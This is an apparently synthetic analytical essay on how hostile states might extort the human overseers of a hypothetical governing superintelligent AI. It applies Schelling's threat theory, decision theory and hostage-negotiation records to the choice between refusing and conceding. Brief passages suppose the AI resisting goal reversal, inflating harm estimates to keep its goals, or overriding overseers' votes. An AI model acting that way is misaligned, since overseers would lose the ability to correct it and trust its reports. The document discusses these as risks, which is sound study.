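# Extortion by hostile states demanding changes to a governing AI

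## The arrangement under threat and what counts as extortion

Extortion of a governing AI's overseers could arise if people let a superintelligent AI run civilization and left some group of humans with the authority to change it. A state that disliked what the AI did, and had no hope of defeating it, could threaten those humans instead. No such AI exists, and very little has been published on this exact case, so the evidence has to come from the theory of threats, the philosophy of coercion, and the record of kidnappings, ransomware attacks and nuclear crises.

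### The steward and its overseers

The *steward* is a superintelligent AI that people have entrusted with governing civilization or its most important functions. The *overseers* are the humans with authority to revise or dissolve it, and they might be a council, a treaty body or an electorate. *Revision* means changing the steward's rules or goals, and *dissolution* means ending its authority altogether.

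*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is the nearest thing to a blueprint for this arrangement. They argue that AI able to do any task as well as a human would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue written-down goals for millions of years. Examples include enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. A steward with overseers combines the two, since it enforces standing rules that a group of people can change. They argue only that such institutions are feasible, and they assume a solution to the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), which nobody has yet. They also think such an institution, once dominant, could suppress outside threats, in which case extortion might never come up.

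Suppose the steward enforces a rule that lets it inspect any site on Earth for weapons of mass destruction. A state announces that it has hidden nuclear weapons from the inspectors, gives the overseers 72 hours to delete the rule, and says it will detonate the weapons if they refuse. The overseers do not know whether the weapons exist. The inspections are meant to find such weapons, but they have not found these, either because the inspectors missed them or because there are none.

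### Why a weak state would threaten the overseers

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. A state that uses brute force takes what it wants, and succeeds if it is stronger than whoever stands in the way. The power to hurt works through the victim's decisions, because the victim acts to avoid the pain. A weaker side can use it against a stronger one. Schelling observes that Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but they could cause enough pain and fear to influence somebody's decision.

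He adds that brute force can only accomplish what needs no collaboration. Deleting the inspection rule by force would mean finding and destroying every copy of it, and Finnveden and his co-authors expect an AI institution to store its values redundantly in many places. But the overseers can delete the rule with a vote, so a state too weak to win a war can still hope to frighten a majority of them into doing it.

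A state could threaten the steward directly, but the overseers hold the authority to grant this demand, so the threat has to persuade them. Schelling remarks that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, which has no driver to fear injury. A steward that cares about human lives differs from such a vehicle because it has something to lose when a state threatens to kill people.

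How easily a threat sways the overseers depends partly on how exposed they are to it. During the bombing of London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic, but a few casualties were not going to coerce him. The bombs terrified the people under them but were mainly a source of disruption to the government. Overseers who live in the threatened cities, or who answer to voters there, are in a position more like the Londoners' than Churchill's.

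### Threats, warnings and bargains

*Extortion* means threatening a harm one would otherwise have no reason to inflict, in order to obtain a concession. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) says that a person making a threat asserts that he will do something in a given situation that he would clearly prefer not to do if it arose. He suggests the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would have an incentive to act anyway and is only pointing this out. For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is normally a threat.

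Some very menacing statements therefore count as warnings. Suppose a state would go to war rather than let inspectors dismantle its only defence against a neighbour, whether or not it could influence anyone by saying so. When it tells the overseers this, it gives them true and useful information. The state in the 72-hour case, by contrast, would gain nothing by detonating its weapons once the overseers had refused, and it mentions detonation only to get the rule removed.

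Ordinary bargaining is hard to distinguish from extortion because both attach a consequence to someone's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion compares a robber with a travel salesman. The robber will harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and the salesman will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays. They differ in whether refusing leaves the person worse off than she would normally be. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, while people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one. A state that offers the steward's scientists access to its laboratories in exchange for a lighter inspection timetable is bargaining like the salesman, provided it didn't already owe anyone that access.

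### What makes a threat credible

A *credible threat* is one whose target has good reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out if refused. Extortion threats are inherently hard to make credible, as a small game from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* shows, with its players relabelled here as the overseers and the state. The overseers move first and either keep the rule or delete it. The state then detonates or does nothing. If the overseers keep the rule and the state does nothing, the overseers get 2 and the state gets 1. If they keep it and the state detonates, both get 0. If they delete it and the state does nothing, the overseers get 1 and the state gets more than 1.

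Without a threat, the overseers keep the rule, because they can see that the state will then get 1 by doing nothing and 0 by detonating, so it will do nothing. If the state commits itself to detonating unless the rule is deleted, and the overseers believe it, they delete the rule, because deleting it gives them 1 and keeping it gives them 0. If they do not believe the commitment, they keep the rule. Schelling points out that the size of the numbers does not matter as long as their order stays the same. The threat would work on overseers who believed it even if the detonation hurt the state far more than it hurt them. Schelling was arguing against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who held that a plausible threat must hurt the victim more than the threatener.

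So the state has to give itself a reason to do what it would rather not do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling's description of threats as "no more than a communication of one's own incentives", which fits his other definition only if a threatener can change those incentives beforehand. A state might hand the decision to a commander who has his own motive for carrying out the threat, or make backing down so humiliating that its leaders would rather go through with it. In the game above, the threat is empty unless that humiliation would lower the state's payoff by more than 1, the amount it gains by not detonating.

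### Deterrence and compellence

*Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop someone from acting, and *compellence*, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone act or undo something. If the state had threatened war to prevent the inspection rule from being adopted, that would have been deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling notes that a threat to make an opponent stop what he is already doing has some of the character of compellence, because the opponent has to change course. This applies to the state's threat even though its leaders may say they are still only deterring inspections.

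Extortion can involve either deterrence or compellence, since a threatener can demand inaction or action. The distinction matters because compellence is usually harder. Someone who deters can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely. Someone who compels needs a deadline, since otherwise the victim can always put off complying. The deadline must leave the victim enough time to comply, but not so much that he has no need to. Seventy-two hours is enough to delete a rule, if the overseers' procedures allow a vote that fast, but too short for the steward to rebuild a country's power grid.

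A compeller must also give the victim a believable assurance that giving in will end the matter. Schelling observes that "move back a mile and I won't shoot" implies a promise not to try for a second mile. He thinks that promise is hard to demonstrate in advance except through a long record of keeping one's word. The state in the 72-hour case has presumably spent years deceiving inspectors, so it lacks such a record.

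### The baseline

Whether a demand counts as extortion depends on a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. In an example from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, which is a beating, but a threat compared with what he is owed. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book on coercion, instead asked whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right. In his view, such a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

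Suppose a state has sabotaged the steward's power stations every month for years and now offers to stop if the inspection rule is dropped. On a predictive baseline, which compares the offer with what the overseers expect to happen, the state is offering a gift. The definition of extortion used here depends instead on the state's reasons. If the state carried out the sabotage only to gain leverage, the offer is extortion, however routine the sabotage has become. If the state acted out of hatred and would have continued regardless, the offer is not extortion by this definition, although Wertheimer could still call it coercion. The definition is narrower than coercion and does not settle who is in the right. Settling that requires a moral baseline, and anyone who holds that threats against an AI project can be lawful self-defence is relying on one.

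A state can cheat on this test by committing itself before it announces anything. Schelling notes in passing that such a commitment changes the incentives, so the later announcement is in effect a warning. For example, a state could wire its hidden weapons to a timer that only the deletion of the rule will stop, and then truthfully tell the overseers. It still seems right to call this extortion, and we can do so by setting the baseline before the state wired the timer. In practice, though, overseers cannot observe what a state would have done without the demand. An extorting state has every reason to present its threat as a warning, and a state with a real grievance may look just like an extorting one.

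### War, weapons of mass destruction and sabotage

A hostile state can threaten three broad kinds of harm. The ratings below are inferences from Schelling's general reasoning about compellence, not measurements.

| | Cost to the threatener | Can the overseers verify the means? | Can the threatener repeat it? | Can the overseers identify the author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | High from the first day | Largely, since armies are hard to hide | Poorly; it exhausts the threatener too | Yes |
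| Weapons of mass destruction | Low to threaten, ruinous to carry out | Poorly, if the weapons are hidden | The threat, yes; the act, only with weapons to spare | Usually, if the state makes the demand openly |
| Sabotage | Low | By suffering a sample | Easily | Often not |

War is a poor means of compellence when the threatening state is the weaker side. Schelling argues that whoever starts a compellent action must be able to bear it for as long as the pressure takes to work. A state that cannot defeat the steward may not last that long.

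Weapons of mass destruction are the opposite case. A state loses little by threatening to use them, but Schelling doubts that holding a large bomb and threatening to throw it will make anybody move, because the threat "is not believable until the bomb is actually thrown", and by then the damage is done. A state with several weapons could make its threat more believable by detonating one in an empty place, or by disclosing one to the inspectors, which would prove that it had built at least one and leave the overseers guessing about the rest. If the overseers then give in, the state still has its remaining weapons and can use them to back another demand.

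Sabotage avoids many of these problems. Schelling compares low-level pressure to a driver who rolls up slowly to the car in his way and nudges its fenders instead of speeding at it. If the other car yields, he can keep going. If it does not, he can back off and perhaps blame an impetuous chauffeur. AI may make this kind of pressure more attractive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that if AI improves cyber-attack faster than cyber-defence, coercion could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. The paper discusses threats against people and AI systems in general, but power stations and data centres under a steward would be obvious targets.

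A saboteur whom nobody can identify escapes retaliation, but he also has no reputation for stopping once his demands are met, so the overseers would have to trust a stranger's assurance that he will.

### What a state could demand, and what the overseers could take back

Demands range from the minor to the total, and the overseers' chances of reversing a concession vary with them:

- Suspending one rule for a fixed period. The suspension ends on its own, but whatever the state built or moved in the meantime is still there.
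- Exempting one state from a rule, or deleting the rule for everyone, as in the 72-hour case. The overseers can restore the text in an afternoon. They cannot restore their knowledge of where the weapons are.
- Changing the steward's goals. A stored copy of the old goals would make this reversible on paper. A steward with new goals might resist the change back, or advise the overseers against it.
- Giving the threatening state a seat or a veto among the overseers. To undo this they may need the vote of the member they want to remove.
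- Abolishing the power of revision. The overseers would have no authority left with which to reverse it.
- Dissolving the steward. Copies of the software may survive, but its authority would not. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. If the steward's authority rested on an agreement like that, the overseers would have to assemble it again, with the same hostile state free to repeat its threat.

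A concession that the overseers can take back gives the threatener a reason to keep its threat in place, although it may seem the obvious choice for overseers who must concede something. Schelling argues that a threatener who needs lasting compliance must have a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can renew. His example is Lord Portal's account of British aircraft bombing the villages of Arab tribesmen. The terms included literal hostages, partly so that the British could enforce good behaviour later without more bombing. If the overseers can restore the inspection rule next month, the state has a strong reason to keep its weapons hidden next month as well. An irreversible concession would remove that reason, but it would leave the overseers no remedy if the state made further demands.

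## The case for refusing every demand

Any concession, reversible or not, leaves the overseers open to another demand, so they might do better to ensure that no state expects a concession. A *no-concessions policy* is a public rule that the overseers will refuse any demand that comes with a threat. Adopting this policy before any threat arrives is a *precommitment*, which means fixing a response in advance in a way that is hard to reverse and that others can see.

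How the overseers answer threats affects how many they receive, and defenders of refusing every demand think that receiving fewer threats matters more than answering each one in the least harmful way. Their argument can hold even if giving in would do less harm once a threat has arrived. In the 72-hour case, for example, deleting the inspection rule might well lead to fewer deaths than keeping it.

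### What a threat is worth to the state

Suppose a state believes that the overseers will concede with probability *a*. If they concede, the state gains G. If they refuse, it loses K, which covers whatever it suffers afterwards: the cost of carrying out the threat and any retaliation, or, if it was bluffing, the embarrassment of doing nothing. On average the threat is worth aG − (1 − a)K to the state, and staying quiet is worth nothing. So the threat pays only when aG is greater than (1 − a)K, which rearranges to

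a > K / (G + K).

With G fixed at 10, the threshold on the right depends heavily on K:

| What a refusal costs the state (K) | Chance of concession above which the threat pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | A war that the state would probably lose |
| 10 | 0.5 | Sabotage that the steward can trace and punish |
| 1 | about 0.09 | An anonymous bluff |

A state that would gain 10 from a concession and lose 90 from a refusal has to be more than 90% sure of a concession, so even overseers who often concede will deter it. A bluffing state is much harder to deter because it loses only 1 when refused. If the overseers refuse nine times out of ten, each bluff still has an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and the state can soon bluff again. The overseers have to refuse more than ten times in eleven before the state can expect a loss. If it loses only 0.1 from a failed bluff, they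 have to refuse more than 100 times in 101.

This is also the main reason for allowing no exceptions. Suppose the overseers refuse every demand except those backed by a believable threat to destroy a city. Any state that can bluff convincingly about such a threat would then almost certainly succeed, however often the overseers refuse other demands. The overseers cannot tell whether the weapons in the 72-hour case exist, so the exception would reward states that have no weapons.

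In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about how future conflicts could cause vast suffering, gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The threatener must stand to gain much more than it could lose. The victim must have little to gain from a successful refusal compared with what it would lose if the threatener followed through. And the threat must hurt the victim much more than the threatener. The last condition matters because a threat that would hurt both sides about equally is harder to believe. The relative size of the losses made no difference in Schelling's game because the victim there already believed the threat.

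Baumann's own example shows how retaliation makes threats easier to deter. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000. By the formula above, her threat pays if Bob's chance of giving in is more than 500/1,500, or one third. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she presses hers, Alice's loss rises to $2,500 and the threshold to about 0.71. Bob can then deter her by refusing three times in ten instead of two times in three. Overseers who can punish an attacker therefore have some room for lapses, but they have very little room when they cannot identify the saboteur.

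None of this works on a state that wants to do the harm for its own sake. If the state would enjoy detonating its weapons, K is negative, the threshold falls below zero, and the state gains from making the threat even if the overseers never concede. On the definition used here, though, a state that would attack anyway is giving a warning, and conceding might not save anyone either. A concession would reliably prevent the attack only if the state wanted the rule gone more than it wanted to attack.

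A harder case is a state that has no interest in the harm until somebody refuses. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist, so that he can burn down that shop and frighten the other nineteen into paying. A state that also means to bully its neighbours could try to make an example of the overseers in the same way. They seem a poor choice, since the state would be giving up the concession it most wants and attacking the target best able to hit back, but a state with modest demands on the overseers and large ones on its neighbours might still choose them.

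### Why a coerced revision costs more than a ransom

Overseers who delete the inspection rule to satisfy a hostile state lose their means of finding the next state's weapons, which is a more serious loss than the money a family pays a kidnapper. Every other state can also see that the first one got its way by making a threat.

Suppose G and K are both 10 for a second state. K is that high because the steward would probably find and seize the state's arsenal after a refusal. The state puts the chance of a concession at 0.2, so a threat is worth 2 − 8 = −6 and it makes none. Then the overseers give in to another state. The second state raises its estimate to 0.6, and with the inspectors gone it expects to lose only 4 if the overseers refuse. A threat is now worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. These numbers are invented, but a coerced revision of this kind should raise the estimated chance of a concession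 and lower the expected loss from a refusal for any state that is watching.

Baumann makes a related point about terrorists who demand $1 million for an American journalist. Paying would strengthen the terrorists and encourage other groups to take hostages, so the total harm could far exceed the loss of $1 million. Ordinary bargaining doesn't have this drawback, since a good bargain encourages others to trade. The overseers are in a worse position than the American government in this example because, depending on the demand, a concession can also weaken the victim. Granting a state a larger fishing quota doesn't reduce the steward's ability to resist the next threat, so the only reason to refuse is that giving in would encourage others to make threats.

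A government can pay a ransom in secret and deny it, but the overseers could hardly hide a change in the rules by which the steward governs everyone. This visibility helps them commit to refusing, because people can stake their reputation on standing firm only if others will learn both what they said at the start and how the matter ended, as Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He adds that negotiators have an advantage if they can point to many other negotiations that a concession would spoil. A union that deals with many factories can say "if I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else", while the owner of a single factory who deals with no other union cannot. Overseers who deal with every state are in the union's position. The record of kidnapping and ransomware can partly show whether extorters make fewer threats against victims who refuse.

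### Committing before the threat arrives

In the essay that later became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explains why people would want to give up their own freedom to choose. "The power to constrain an adversary," he writes, "may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. If he says he won't go higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must then choose between selling for $16,000 and keeping the house.

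The same essay advises people who expect threats to do what the threatener wants to prevent before he can object, to commit themselves to doing it, or to be obstinate or impossible to reach. A kidnapper, for example, cannot collect a ransom from a family he cannot contact. Schelling stresses that they must do this before the threatener commits himself, and that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the threat is delivered. He also thinks that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle rather than a number. A union cannot convincingly insist on exactly $2.07½ an hour, but it can insist on a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce that figure. By the same reasoning, a rule against granting anything under threat should be easier to defend than a rule against concessions above a certain size, since a state will always ask why the limit could not be slightly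 higher.

The house buyer's bet is vulnerable because the seller can look for the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel it. A hostile state will likewise look for any person or committee that can release the overseers from their policy.

A state can use all of these methods itself, and it may commit first. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways for a threatener to become believable: bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or seem irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). If the state has wired its weapons to a timer before the overseers have any policy, announcing a policy of refusal will only guarantee the detonation. The best reply is that the overseers can commit first, because they can adopt the policy on the day they take office, while a state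 still has to build its weapons, hide them and decide what to ask for. But this reply fails against any state that already had hidden weapons when people set the steward up.

Two sides can also make incompatible commitments before either hears of the other's. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in a society where certain words are binding from the moment of signing. If each signs an incompatible commitment before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, although both wanted one. Hammond and colleagues worry about a "commitment race" of this sort between actors who use AI. They note that a commitment may be believable only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives states a reason to hand control of their weapons to AI systems. If everyone thinks the first to commit wins, they are likely to rush into commitments they have not thought through.

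A 2019 research agenda on cooperation and conflict from the Effective Altruism Foundation models this as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. As a remedy, it suggests "careful commitments", in which each side commits to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular division of whatever they are fighting over. If both use the same method to work out a fair division, neither has to carry out its threat. The agenda describes the scheme as brittle, because it fails if the two sides use different methods or estimate the stakes differently. The scheme also conflicts with a strict no-concessions policy, because any division gives the state something in return for its threat.

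If a threat fails to move the overseers, they have one option left, which is to help the state interpret its own words in a way that lets it back down. Schelling observes that both sides would by then like to undo the commitment behind the threat, and that one side can sometimes help the other find such an interpretation. If the state promised to detonate "unless the inspections end", and the inspectors had already finished that year's round, the overseers could publicize that fact without changing anything.

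A superintelligent steward's insight could make it easier to extort. Baumann finds no obvious winner even when two agents can read each other's source code. The victim might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might not make the threat. It is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to following through and the victim, foreseeing that, gives in. He also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. If the steward can confirm that a state's timer is real and that nobody can stop it, the state has a good reason to build one.

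### Refusing even when the threat is real

The obvious way to remove that reason is to refuse whether or not the threat is credible. Some decision theorists think a rational agent would do this. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that an agent should choose a whole policy, meaning a plan for what to do after each thing it might observe, rather than decide afresh after every observation. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless* because it picks the policy before taking its observations into account. In the paper's blackmail example, the blackmailer can predict the agent's answer and blackmails only agents who would pay, so the policy of never paying does better.

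Yudkowsky and Soares defend a closely related view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They discuss Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if he is going to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the hitchhiker is safely in the city, he gains nothing by paying, but if he is the sort of person who reasons that way, the driver will have seen it and left him to die. Yudkowsky and Soares advise acting as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act, which means that the hitchhiker should pay and that the victim of a blackmailer who can predict him should not.

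Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it brings about, object that refusing cannot change what the blackmailer has already predicted. Once the threat has been made, they think the victim should choose whichever response does less harm. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory method for working out which facts about the world depend on how an agent decides, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their own theory. The overseers don't have to wait for a solution. In a similar puzzle about a predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares note, followers of the rival theories would also bind themselves if they had advance notice. Overseers who know that threats may come have that notice, so both camps can recommend a policy beforehand. They disagree about whether to stick to it if the overseers find they can still back out.

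The case for refusing assumes that the state knows the policy and believes it. Yudkowsky and Soares test this assumption with a blackmailer who has a program that would do $1 million of damage to both her and her victim unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If her predictions are always right, she never threatens a victim who would refuse. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 a payer loses. Above 0.1%, paying is cheaper. The threshold is this low because the damage is a thousand times the demand. If a state threatened to detonate a nuclear weapon in a city unless one inspection rule was changed, the ratio could easily be higher, which would make the threshold even lower.

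Real states are nowhere near 99.9% accurate. Todd Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, compares coercers to poker players, who can see their own cards but not anyone else's. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes how threats can go wrong even when both sides are sensible. A simple threat game has two stable outcomes. Either the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, or the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. If the threatener expects the first outcome and the target plays for the second, the result is a threat and a refusal, which is the worst outcome for both.

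The overseers can narrow the gap by publishing the policy and publicly refusing small demands. A state with AI advisers would probably at least consider the policy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models in simulated nuclear crises reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of their games, depending on the model. But there is some reason to doubt that refusing small demands will convince a state that the overseers would refuse large ones. One of the models, Claude, did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but only 27% of the time at middle levels, where it usually went further than it had said. This was one model in 21 games, and it erred towards aggression, whereas the worry about the overseers is that they will give in. Still, a state might reasonably conclude that overseers who refuse demands over fishing quotas could give in when a city is at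 stake.

Defenders of the policy have to accept that some states will still make threats, and that these will tend to be states that have misread the overseers and may be committed to carrying them out. They argue that making an exception for such states would bring back threats from all the bluffers who can imitate them.

### Building refusal into the steward

A promise to refuse might be easier to believe from the steward itself than from a committee of humans. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with at least human-level ability in every area) that can rewrite its own goals. They suggest that it might give itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail. If it did so publicly, and potential blackmailers believed it would never give in even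 to a threat it thought credible, they "would likely leave the AGI alone". The same change could protect it from threats of astronomically large harm that are very unlikely to be carried out. An AGI that just multiplied the harm by its probability might surrender to anyone who claimed to own a doomsday machine, even if it put the chance that the claim was true at one in a trillion.

They see two difficulties with the change. First, it deters nobody unless others can observe it, perhaps by inspecting the AGI's code. Second, blackmail, like extortion in general, is hard to separate from ordinary bargaining. When two people have to divide $100, someone who insists on $80 looks rather like a blackmailer, while someone who insists on $50 does not. A poor definition of blackmail could prevent the steward from making ordinary deals, such as paying one hostile state to side with it against another.

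Miller and colleagues also imagine a case close to a coerced revision. An AGI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, which they seal by each adopting the goal of making both. Then a third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their shared goals the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The first AGI has now accepted two changes that each looked like an improvement at the time, and it ends up opposed to the only thing it originally wanted. As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues propose that an AGI should accept a new goal only if the change also looks good by the standards of its earlier goals. The overseers could likewise test each proposed revision against the steward's founding rules as well as its current ones, so that a series of small concessions could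 not add up to something they would have rejected at the start.

In the arrangement considered here, though, humans can revise the steward. Even if it fiercely disliked giving in, a state could still threaten the overseers, who could vote to remove that dislike along with the inspection rule. Miller and his co-authors make a similar point about an AGI that can rewrite itself. They argue that others have less reason to trust its reputation, because it can repair a broken one with another rewrite. The designers could instead let the steward reject any revision that it judged to be coerced, but it would then be deciding which of the overseers' votes to count, and they would lose the authority that the arrangement was supposed to leave them. To keep that authority, the overseers have to make the promise to refuse themselves, and its value depends on their ability to keep it as a deadline approaches.

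## The case for conceding when refusal would cost more

As the deadline approaches in the 72-hour case, the overseers may conclude that keeping their promise to refuse would probably kill more people than breaking it. Those who favour conceding think the overseers should then break it. They think the overseers should judge each threat by the harm that refusing and conceding would each cause, and follow a rule against concessions only as long as it saves lives.

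### One threat and many

Let q be the probability that the state carries out its threat if the overseers refuse, H the harm it would then do, and L the harm from conceding. The expected harm from refusing is qH, so conceding is better whenever qH is greater than L. Suppose the hidden weapons would kill 1,000,000 people and the overseers put the chance of detonation after a refusal at 0.1. They also expect 20,000 people to die eventually if they concede and inspectors can no longer look for weapons. Refusing then leads to 100,000 expected deaths, five times as many as conceding. The overseers can therefore have good reason to concede even if they think the state is very probably bluffing.

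Defenders of refusal reply that conceding attracts more threats. If conceders face C threats over some long period and refusers face R, conceding costs C × L in total and refusing costs R × qH. Refusing is the better policy only if

C / R > qH / L.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 5. If refusers would face two threats in fifty years, they would lose 200,000 lives on average, and conceders would have to face more than ten threats before they lost as many. The result depends heavily on q, as the table shows for the same H and L:

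| Chance that the state carries out a refused threat (q) | Expected deaths from refusing once | Refusing is the better policy if conceding multiplies threats by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 (refusing already wins the single case) |

The overseers should estimate q from the threats that refusers actually receive, and it will be higher if a firm policy has discouraged bluffers. A reputation for refusing is also more useful when threats are frequent. *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations* (Dolnik, 2003) reports an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 kidnappings a year in the late 1990s, so a reputation for refusing ransoms would have had many chances to deter kidnappers. The overseers might receive one nuclear threat in a generation. If they refuse it and lose a city, they may never get much use out of the reputation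 they gain.

The comparison also rests on the assumption that conceding ends the threat. If there is a 2% chance that the state detonates its weapons anyway, conceding leads to 40,000 expected deaths instead of 20,000, and the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5.

A more serious difficulty is that the state chooses the demand. If it knows that the overseers will accept any loss smaller than qH, it can demand a concession that loses 99,000 lives. Conceding still saves 1,000 more lives than refusing in that single case, but refusing becomes the better policy if conceding attracts just over 1% more threats. So overseers who decide case by case need to be able to bargain demands down.

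The overseers also have to guess q. Ellsberg stresses that a victim's estimates of the risks are subjective, and concludes that successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic. With H at a million and L at 20,000, the state only has to convince the overseers that the chance it will detonate is above 2%.

### Counting the losses in deaths

L is the least reliable number in this comparison. The 20,000 deaths are an estimate of how many people might die years later in wars and attacks, from weapons nobody found in time. The steward could probably estimate the figure better than any human could, but the overseers would then be asking an AI how much harm would come from changing it. If the state had demanded new goals for the steward, a steward that wanted to keep its present goals would have a reason to overstate L.

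Some losses are not deaths. If the overseers give the state a veto, people everywhere lose part of their say in how the steward governs them, and there is no agreed way to convert that loss into lives. But the overseers can still ask whether what they are protecting is worth 100,000 lives, the expected loss from refusing. Few people would say that a fishing quota is, but many more might say that the steward is, if the world's food and medicine had come to depend on it. In that case the comparison favours refusing even without considering deterrence, so someone who decides by this comparison can consistently concede small demands and refuse to dissolve the steward.

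Another reason to concede is what the overseers owe the people who would die if they refused. Faure (2021), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, grants that negotiating for hostages deals more with the symptoms of terrorism than with its cause, but holds that in the short term the authorities must act to save lives. The residents of a threatened city could make the same argument to the overseers. A policy of refusal benefits people everywhere by discouraging later threats, but the harm falls mostly on the one city the state picks, whose residents may never have agreed to bear it.

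Defenders of refusal can answer that the overseers owe just as much to the 20,000 people who would die later, even though nobody can name them yet. That's true, but the comparison already counts those people, and there are fewer of them. Defenders can also say that people who didn't yet know where they would live would all choose the policy with the fewest total deaths. That seems right if every city runs a similar risk, and the choice then depends again on whether conceding attracts five times as many threats. It's less convincing if a state would always aim at the same few capitals, because the people who live there know that they would be the ones killed after a refusal.

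### What negotiators do before they concede

Negotiating before the deadline is an alternative to refusing or conceding. Police forces routinely negotiate with hostage-takers and usually give up very little. Dolnik reports that about 80% of the incidents in an FBI database ended peacefully, with no injuries to hostages or perpetrators. He also cites figures in which containment and negotiation succeeded 95% of the time, while armed assaults had a 78% rate of injury or death.

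Much of this success comes from using up time. A hostage-taker surrounded by police gets tired and hungry, and expects less as the hours pass. Under the FBI's guidelines, negotiators can trade food, drink, transport and money, but should get something in return for everything they give. The negotiator is never the person in command, so he can always say he has to ask someone else. When a deadline approaches, he offers a believable reason for missing it, such as a bank holiday or heavy traffic. If the hostage-taker lets the deadline pass, he shows that he is reluctant to kill, and if he kills someone, he will probably provoke an assault.

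The overseers could do much of this. Kidnappers commonly supply "proof of life", such as a photograph of the captive holding that morning's newspaper. The overseers could similarly ask the state to prove that its weapons exist before they discuss anything else. A bluffing state would have to make excuses, which would lower q. The overseers could offer to postpone one inspection in return for a longer deadline. They could also find out why the state wants the rule gone. If it mainly fears that a neighbour will learn the layout of its air defences, the steward could keep the inspection results secret and leave the rule in place.

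FBI negotiators will never hand over weapons, because the hostage-taker's own weapon may be fake and a real one would let him carry out his threat. Deleting the inspection rule has the same drawback, because a state that was bluffing about its weapons could then build them.

Small exchanges also seem less likely than large ones to encourage others. Dolnik cites research by Richard Hayes, who found that governments with a history of large concessions to hostage-takers tended to suffer more terrorism afterwards, but found no such increase after minor concessions such as food or safe passage. In 1972, for example, members of the Palestinian group Black September seized the Israeli embassy in Bangkok. After 19 hours of negotiation, they released their hostages and dropped all their other demands in return for safe passage out of the country. Black September strongly criticized them for backing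 down, although the group did get publicity, which was one of its aims.

These methods work less well on people who have planned ahead. The high success rates come mostly from hostage-takers who had not, mainly emotionally disturbed people, criminals caught during a robbery, and men in violent domestic disputes. A state that has hidden nuclear weapons for years is more like a kidnapper, whom the police cannot surround because they do not know where he is. The FBI lists eight conditions for a negotiable incident, and Dolnik marks five of them as absent from most kidnappings, including a contained location and time to build trust. The 72-hour case lacks both. It does better on some of the other conditions, because the state's leaders presumably want to live, have said what they want, can talk to the overseers directly and can call off the threat.

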